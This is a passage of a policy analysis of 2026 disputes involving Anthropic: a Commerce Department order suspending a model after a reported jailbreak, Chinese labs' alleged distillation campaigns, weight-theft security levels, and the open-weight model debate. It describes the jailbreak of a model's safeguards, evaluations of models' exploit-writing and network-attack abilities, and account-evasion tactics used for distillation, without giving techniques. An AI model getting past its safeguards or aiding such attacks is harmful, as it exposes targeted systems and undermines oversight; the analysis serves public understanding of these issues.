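Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but they can also apply inside the country. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, this legally counts as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country.

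Neither case obviously covers a hosted model. When a user in Toronto sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, the weights never leave the United States. In his letter, Lutnick treated the access itself as a release of controlled technology. Under that interpretation, answering the user in Toronto is an export, and answering a Canadian in San Francisco is a deemed export.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick cited. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence for a product that might otherwise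 reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The department fairly often sends similar "is-informed" letters to firms selling chip equipment to China. This letter covered all foreigners worldwide, whereas such letters normally concern particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The main legal objection was that the department had long held the opposite view of remote access. It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

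It was also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not name such an item. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Even if both objections fail, a risk involving Chinese and Russian spies is an odd legal basis for barring Canadians and Britons.

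Four House members from both parties questioned the procedure in a letter dated 18 June, asking whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the department's letter did not need one (S&P Global (2026)).

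No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a startup that was building Fable 5 into its legal software, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing export category covers cloud-hosted models. Legion dropped the case when access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers at Spencer Fane. The government can therefore still threaten other labs with this untested power.

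### How serious the bypass was

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the order, so the government's case comes mostly from officials' later statements. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and that Dario Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it. DigitalToday reported that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

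Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything and disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, described the jailbreak as narrow and the software flaws Fable had found as minor and already known. Anthropic argued that requiring every lab to withdraw a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

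Two weeks later, Anthropic published more detailed results, reporting that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order did not deny China anything described in the report.

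Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence suggests this jailbreak added little danger.

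The government could still have reasonably worried about the next jailbreak. The model behind Fable was better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so a complete failure of its safeguards would have mattered more. An administration official told Axios that other labs' models were not a national security threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. On that argument, Amazon's finding was a warning about the safeguards, even if the flaws were trivial. But Anthropic had said when it launched Fable that it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and the government had let the launch go ahead.

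Officials were also concerned about China, separately from the jailbreak. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut it off without being threatened. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the June order. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

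### Was the order a punishment?

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. When the Commerce Department ordered the suspension three months later, some people suspected that the administration was disciplining Anthropic for refusing.

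Judges have disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation as unlawful retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which was not "consistent with a genuine fear" of sabotage (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law and rejected the retaliation claim (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Neither ruling was about the export order, which came from a different department, but Lin's makes it easier to believe that this administration would use a security power against a critic.

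There is better evidence against a link to the Pentagon dispute. Sacks and a White House official both denied one, though they would have done so even if it existed. More importantly, the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and sold its models, so it stood to lose money if the government overreacted. Axios also reported that the White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic since the dispute.

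The government then treated a rival in a similar way. On 13 June Axios reported that an official had said any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. On 26 June OpenAI, which was not part of the Pentagon dispute, released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The treatment was not identical, because the government made a request and did not publicly threaten penalties, although OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

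More plausibly, officials were punishing Anthropic for how it behaved that week. They complained that it had failed to "honor" the 2 June executive order, although compliance was voluntary. One said of the company, "They screwed us". Someone familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change in attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Kessler later told Congress that labs now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the voluntary scheme.

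The breadth of the order and the officials' own words suggest that, besides addressing a security concern, they wanted to teach Anthropic, and probably the other labs, to do as they asked. Security concerns alone might well have led the government to ask Anthropic to pause Fable for a few days while experts checked Amazon's report. They gave it much less reason to bar Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom were presumably needed to help repair the safeguards, or to withhold the details of the threat, though haste explains part of this.

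### What the shutdown cost

The order took away a tool that security teams were using to find flaws in their own systems, ten days after Anthropic had widened Glasswing. More than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the government to lift the ban, complaining that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). They wanted the product themselves, but many were also the people Glasswing was meant to help.

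Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. A rough guess can be based on the analyst's August estimate that Fable accounted for 11% of revenue. At April's annualised rate of $30 billion, that share would be about $9 million a day, or $160 million over 18 days. Total revenue was probably higher by June, but Fable had been on sale for only three days and would not yet have reached its August share, and many customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime. The damage to Anthropic's reputation as a dependable supplier, while it was preparing to sell shares, is harder to estimate.

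The suspension gave rivals a chance to win customers, but there are no public figures showing that they gained sales from it. Anyone could still switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could not take full advantage because the government had also limited its newer model.

Foreign governments learned that the US government could cut off their access to American models within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. They conclude that the risk of depending on American AI was no longer theoretical. According to the news site The State of AI, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the episode before a G7 meeting as a warning about relying on American technology.

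These governments have few alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and think only a handful of other countries could build competitive models. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models in reserve. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that some countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. If many did, an order meant to protect American security would have helped China, but so far this is a prediction.

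### Anthropic on the receiving end

Anthropic declared a model too dangerous for general release in April, then in June fought a government that said much the same about the model's successor. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson asked why the company would resist a government "doing exactly what you claim to want". He answered that Anthropic sincerely believes it understands the danger better than anyone else, and therefore wants the final say over how people use its models.

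Anthropic answered that it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The June order met none of these conditions, so opposing it was consistent with supporting regulation. Anthropic's reaction to the jailbreak also followed from what it had published at launch, before it knew anyone would ask it to withdraw the model.

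But when officials asked it to take Fable down, it could have voluntarily done so for a weekend while it found out what they were worried about. By the rough estimate above, that would have cost it less than $30 million. It kept the model on sale until the government forced it to stop, which supports Sacks's complaint that it had put a consumer product ahead of safety. In its defence, officials had given it 90 minutes and no details, and it may have feared that agreeing once would invite more such demands.

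Revenue alone does not explain Anthropic's conduct in both disputes. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It could probably have avoided that loss by dropping its two restrictions on military use. It wanted tighter limits than the government did in that dispute, and looser ones in June. Thompson's explanation fits both disputes, since each time Anthropic insisted on its own judgement of the danger and accepted a serious conflict over it.

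Anthropic gave up some of that independence to get Fable back on sale. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models and asked for the rules to become "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer. That request is consistent with a belief in regulation, but equal treatment would also protect Anthropic from being the only company whose best model the government takes off the market.

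## Keeping models from China: sales bans, distillation and theft of weights

The June order kept Fable 5 from foreigners for 18 days. Anthropic had already spent much longer trying to keep its models from Chinese companies without being ordered to. It refuses to sell to them, tries to stop them from training their own models on Claude's answers, and guards its weights against theft. All three measures can protect both American security and Anthropic's revenue, but some cost the company much more than others.

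### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea before it tightened its terms in September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries abroad, and The Decoder mentioned a growing number of these in Singapore. The new terms exclude any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, whether directly or through other companies.

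Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* gives both national security and commercial reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services even if its managers object, so a product built on Claude could serve the Chinese military. Anthropic added that companies subject to Chinese law could use distillation to improve their own AI and compete with American firms.

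The security concern had some basis. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it had concluded in September 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases (Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*). But hackers can evade a rule about ownership by hiding their identity, so the rule is better suited to ordinary companies that might pass on what they build.

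All the figures for the lost revenue come from Anthropic. An unnamed executive told the Financial Times that the loss would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). By February 2026, during the dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei put it at several hundred million (NDTV's *Anthropic Blocks AI Access For Firms Linked To Chinese Communist Party*). Anthropic has not published the calculation, and Zhou's list of the China-related disclosures in the prospectus includes no amount.

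The claimed loss can still be compared with Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $7 billion in October 2025, up from $1 billion nine months earlier (Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). A loss of $100 million to $300 million a year would have been 1.4% to 4.3% of that revenue. Over those nine months, Anthropic added $300 million in annualised revenue about every two weeks on average. The loss may have been smaller, because some barred companies kept buying through resellers, or larger, if Chinese customers' spending would have grown as fast as everyone else's.

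Other American labs seem to have imposed weaker restrictions than Anthropic. OpenAI's products were also unavailable inside China, so Anthropic was not the first to limit sales there, as Semafor had reported. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate committee in December that his company was the only frontier lab to exclude majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He had an interest in saying so, but a rival with the same rule could easily have contradicted him. Meta and OpenAI have also published weights that people in China can download, although they kept their best models closed.

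The breadth of Anthropic's ban suggests that the company had motives beyond protecting itself from competitors. A lab that cared only about profit might have excluded Alibaba and other companies that build their own models. It would have had less reason to turn away a Chinese-owned carmaker or games studio, which is unlikely to train a rival to Claude.

Anthropic benefited from the ban because it made the company look like a reliable partner to the US government, which had awarded it a two-year, $200 million defence agreement in July 2025. Amodei cited the ban in October when he defended the company against political critics. But goodwill in Washington was not guaranteed to make up for the lost sales, and by the following March the Pentagon had blacklisted the company anyway. The ban is fairly good evidence of a security motive, although it cost Anthropic only a small share of its revenue.

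### How distillation works

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still learn from its answers. It starts by writing a large number of prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as fixing faulty code. It sends them to the stronger model, often called the teacher, and stores the replies. Then it trains its own model, the student, to write the same replies by adjusting the student's weights to reduce

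loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. A probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. After many millions of such corrections, the student tends to answer new prompts of the same kind much as the teacher would.

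Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the word "distillation" inaccurate for training on text from another company's model. In strict distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token, but an outside customer normally sees only the finished text. That text can still be very useful for training, especially if the teacher writes out its reasoning.

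Copiers can also use the teacher model in the student's reinforcement learning, to grade the student's attempts or generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and DeepSeek's experiment with R1 shows which abilities the smaller models keep. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. Epoch AI compared their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

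| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, but it lost more than half of the teacher's score on the other two benchmarks. Distilled models also tend to recall fewer facts, and some do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

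Distillation doesn't copy the teacher model's weights or any safeguards outside the model, such as the classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5. It also doesn't reveal how the developer trained the teacher. A lab that wants its model to reason well in many settings will probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)). In a letter dated 10 June, it accused people connected to Alibaba's Qwen lab of a larger effort that used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Reuters report in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic sent the letter to senators and White House officials (The Next Web's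 *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*).

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, image analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
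| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks done independently |

The accounts came largely from resellers, who offer access to Claude where Anthropic doesn't sell it. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic noticed. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

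Anthropic said it had identified the three labs from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms. It also said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Anthropic's February post includes no reply from the three labs. The Trump administration called unauthorised distillation by Chinese companies "unacceptable" in an April memo, but this doesn't independently confirm any particular accusation.

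Even if every number is right, the accusations differ greatly in importance. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, it got a little over 1 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 4 billion it took to distill R1. DeepSeek may have benefited from using Claude as a grader, but these figures don't suggest that it owed its success to copying Claude.

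MiniMax collected enough of Claude's answers to matter, and did so cheaply. At Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $25 per million output tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost at most $2.5 million, while developing a frontier model costs billions. Anthropic therefore had far more to lose from a cheaper competitor than it could earn by selling the answers.

### How far copying closes the gap

Many Chinese labs have much less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It asked whether the smaller labs could make up for having less compute by inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods or training on the answers of the leaders' models.

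Better methods help both sides, and large labs can run more experiments to find them. Researchers and ideas also move in both directions, and a lab that copies a published method still needs months to train a new model. Training on the answers of a leading lab's model, however, mostly helps the lab that is behind.

The evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the data. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model distilled from a larger one, only about 56% of the time. From examples like these, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation made a lab's compute go four times as far, for instance, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times.

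This supports Anthropic's complaint that copying erodes its lead, but only partly supports its wider argument. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. Distilling at scale requires chips, but if distillation can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, labs that keep pace must also be getting more of it or doing good research of their own.

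In its June letter, Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Alibaba was more likely learning from weaker models that Anthropic sold to everyone than copying Mythos, because Anthropic had given Mythos only to vetted organisations and the alleged campaign ended four days before Fable 5 went on sale.

### Whom a ban on copying protects

Anthropic argues on security grounds that a copied model keeps dangerous abilities but not the safeguards, and that the Chinese government could use it for hacking or surveillance. If the copier publishes the weights, anyone else could do the same. The argument is most plausible for hacking, because the accused labs wanted coding skill above all, and a model that is good at writing software is usually better at attacking it. None of the abilities Anthropic listed involved biological weapons. Chinese labs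 can add their own safeguards, though Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to keep the American ones.

The commercial argument rests on fewer assumptions. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese labs were using distillation to "freeload" on American investment and extract trade secrets. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that copying could make its models less distinctive and let competitors launch products at lower cost. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, thought investors would worry most about the effect on profits (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, was less worried because he thought American businesses did not yet trust Chinese models enough to switch.

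A lab interested only in profit would therefore fight distillation about as hard as Anthropic does. It would ban the accounts involved, build software to detect copying, and try to make its answers less useful for training. It would also ask for government help, as Anthropic did when it urged Congress to tighten chip controls in response, and as Amodei did again in July. Anthropic's conduct is almost no evidence that it sincerely fears China, though it is consistent with such a fear.

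American law offers little protection against distillation. Kevin Wolf, who used to run export controls at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". At the time, the department was treating such access to Fable 5 as an export, on the untested theory in Lutnick's letter. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department clearer authority over foreigners' use of American technology through the cloud when that use could seriously endanger national security. But the accused labs allegedly used false accounts to evade Anthropic's own ban, so enforcing a legal ban would also depend on detecting such accounts.

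### Guarding the weights

Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model. They would not need to train another model on its outputs, and the lab could not monitor how they used it. Refusing to sell Claude to a Chinese carmaker does little for American security if a Chinese intelligence agency can steal the weights, so how well a lab protects its weights is a useful test of its concern about China.

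The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts to work out what protecting weights would require. It identified 38 ways of stealing them, including bribing employees and breaking into data centres, and proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a lab at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
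| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading states' intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

A lab has good commercial reason to reach level 3, because criminals could sell stolen weights and a rival could use them to offer the same service. The higher levels are harder to justify to shareholders. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop, concluded that no company can handle state attackers alone and called for public investment in measures that companies "cannot justify commercially". Several of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security services to labs and governments and could gain from such spending. But the argument holds regardless of who makes it, since a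 lab pays to stop a foreign army from getting its model while the whole country benefits.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5, based on an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The lab would keep the weights in a sealed part of a network with no outside connections, in buildings designed like those that hold state secrets. It would also physically limit how fast data could leave. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and at one megabyte per second, a thief who had got past every other defence would need almost 12 days to copy each terabyte.

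Under these rules, a lab could use a level 5 model for its own research but couldn't sell access through an API, because customers can't reach a network with no outside connections. The limit on outgoing data could also make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. If a lab accepted these restrictions for its best model, that would be strong evidence that it feared foreign governments.

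By 2026, no lab had announced that it had reached level 5. The draft is meant to give labs the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, which suggests interest but doesn't commit either company. Thiergart and colleagues also found that the AI chips on sale lacked some of the protections level 5 requires, so even a willing lab would have to wait for manufacturers to add them.

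The labs' formal promises were more modest. When Anthropic activated stronger protection for its weights in May 2025, its safety framework covered criminal groups and corporate spies but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework recommends roughly level 2 for models that could help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction. It recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but only if the rest of the field does the same. Both commercial caution and concern for security could explain that condition, because acting alone would put DeepMind at a disadvantage and a foreign agency could steal a similar model from a less careful lab.

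In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover far more than protection against theft, and they measure written commitments, not actual security. Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments so vague that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them.

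The clearest known sacrifice is Anthropic's decision to delay training a new base model by more than a month so that it could improve its protection against theft. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth. Anthropic has not said publicly which attackers the new protections are meant to stop. The delay is better evidence of a security motive if they were meant to stop state agencies, because a profit-seeking lab might have accepted the same delay just to protect itself against criminals.

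Even if a lab protected its weights perfectly, its methods could still leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on an important technique in a brief conversation. Amodei has said that a few lines of code may contain secrets worth $100 million, and that people trying to steal them "may be succeeding" (Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*). A competitor would value these secrets as much as a foreign government would, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to guard them even without a security one.

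### What Anthropic paid for each measure

Of the three measures, only the sales ban clearly cost Anthropic more revenue than it protected. It turned away customers who posed little commercial threat, and other labs apparently kept selling to such companies. Blocking distillation almost certainly saved Anthropic money, since the copiers paid it little and could have used its models' answers to undercut its prices.

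Weights are a lab's most valuable property, so most of the protections that labs are known to have promised would make commercial sense even without a national security motive. Protection against foreign intelligence agencies would be much stronger evidence of that motive, because it costs more than the commercial benefit would justify. If Anthropic fears the Chinese government as much as it says, it has reason to pay for that protection even when its competitors don't. By late 2026, Anthropic had given up a month of training and a few percent of its sales, but it had not shown that it could keep its weights from the Chinese government.

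## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

Refusing to sell Claude to Chinese companies does not stop them from building and publishing their own models. In July 2026, one such model came so close in capability to the best American models that US officials considered restricting its use. The American labs then had to say what they thought the government should do about other developers' weights.

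### Kimi K3 and the reports of a ban

The Beijing lab Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot claimed it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5. K3 ranked first on a public leaderboard for website code, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* partly attributed a fall in technology shares the next day to the model.

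The Decoder put K3's price at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 70% below Fable 5's. But a task cost about $0.94 on average, about the same as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tokens were nearly twice as expensive. K3 evidently needed more tokens to do the same work. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* was therefore too generous in describing K3 as approaching American performance "at a fraction of the cost". The greater threat to the closed labs was that other firms could soon host K3 themselves and compete with Moonshot on price.

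K3 was further behind at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, published a joint evaluation on 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards a working exploit. K3 never reached the last stage, which was running the attacker's own code, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20 flaws. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

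By then the government was already discussing restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* dates reports of a revived push to ban Chinese models to 20 July. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve the American lead, so its motives included both security and economic rivalry. It also considered sanctions against Chinese labs it accused of distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models.

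### Who signed the letter, and when

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter published on 24 July by 25 companies and organisations, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft had led the effort together, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave Microsoft the main role. But many people treated the letter as the work of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who promoted it in his first post on X.

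Most of the signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Forlini points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, were trying to rely on it less. If they succeed, companies running open-weight models could become Nvidia's main market. Replit, which builds software tools on other firms' models, wanted cheaper models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone would welcome.

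Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta had put a closed version of Muse Spark on sale two weeks earlier, so the claim is true only if that model falls short of the frontier. The letter also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, while accepting targeted legal action against unlawful copying. That position suited Meta, which still trailed the leading labs.

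OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, called them the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

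OpenAI's signature was a less sudden reversal than it looked. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI's spokesperson also told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that the US needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing".

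OpenAI continued to take both positions after signing. On 17 August Brockman warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The letter didn't oblige anyone to publish a model or rule out testing, so OpenAI could sign it without changing its policy or losing a sale. Forlini suggests OpenAI also signed because it didn't want Washington deciding which models companies could offer. It had recently had to release GPT-5.6 to a government-approved list.

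Axios argued that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights. This explains Nvidia's position well, but not why Anthropic behaved differently from OpenAI and Google, which also depend on closed models. Refusing to sign made Anthropic unpopular with developers and the White House while it was preparing to sell shares. A company concerned only with its commercial position could have signed and kept lobbying, as OpenAI did.

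### Amodei's case against a ban and for controls

Dario Amodei answered the criticism on 27 July in a statement Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He described two fears and argued that a ban on business use would address neither.

His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. That danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights or which model an American company uses. The most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

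Amodei also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights can add to these dangers because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But a ban on business use would restrict the wrong people, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and an attacker could still download K3 as easily as before. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and said that had never been his goal.

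He made three proposals instead:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. Amodei believes China can't make enough chips of its own to overtake American labs.
- The government should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier but not past it.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release.

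The argument about attackers is sound, but much of it also applies to mandatory testing. An American law could stop Meta from publishing a model that failed the tests, but attackers everywhere could still download one published by a lab in Beijing. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this possible because China also has reason to fear AI-designed biological weapons. If China refused, the tests would restrain American open-weight developers much more than Chinese ones, and American companies wanting a strong open model might use a Chinese one.

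### The charge of regulatory capture

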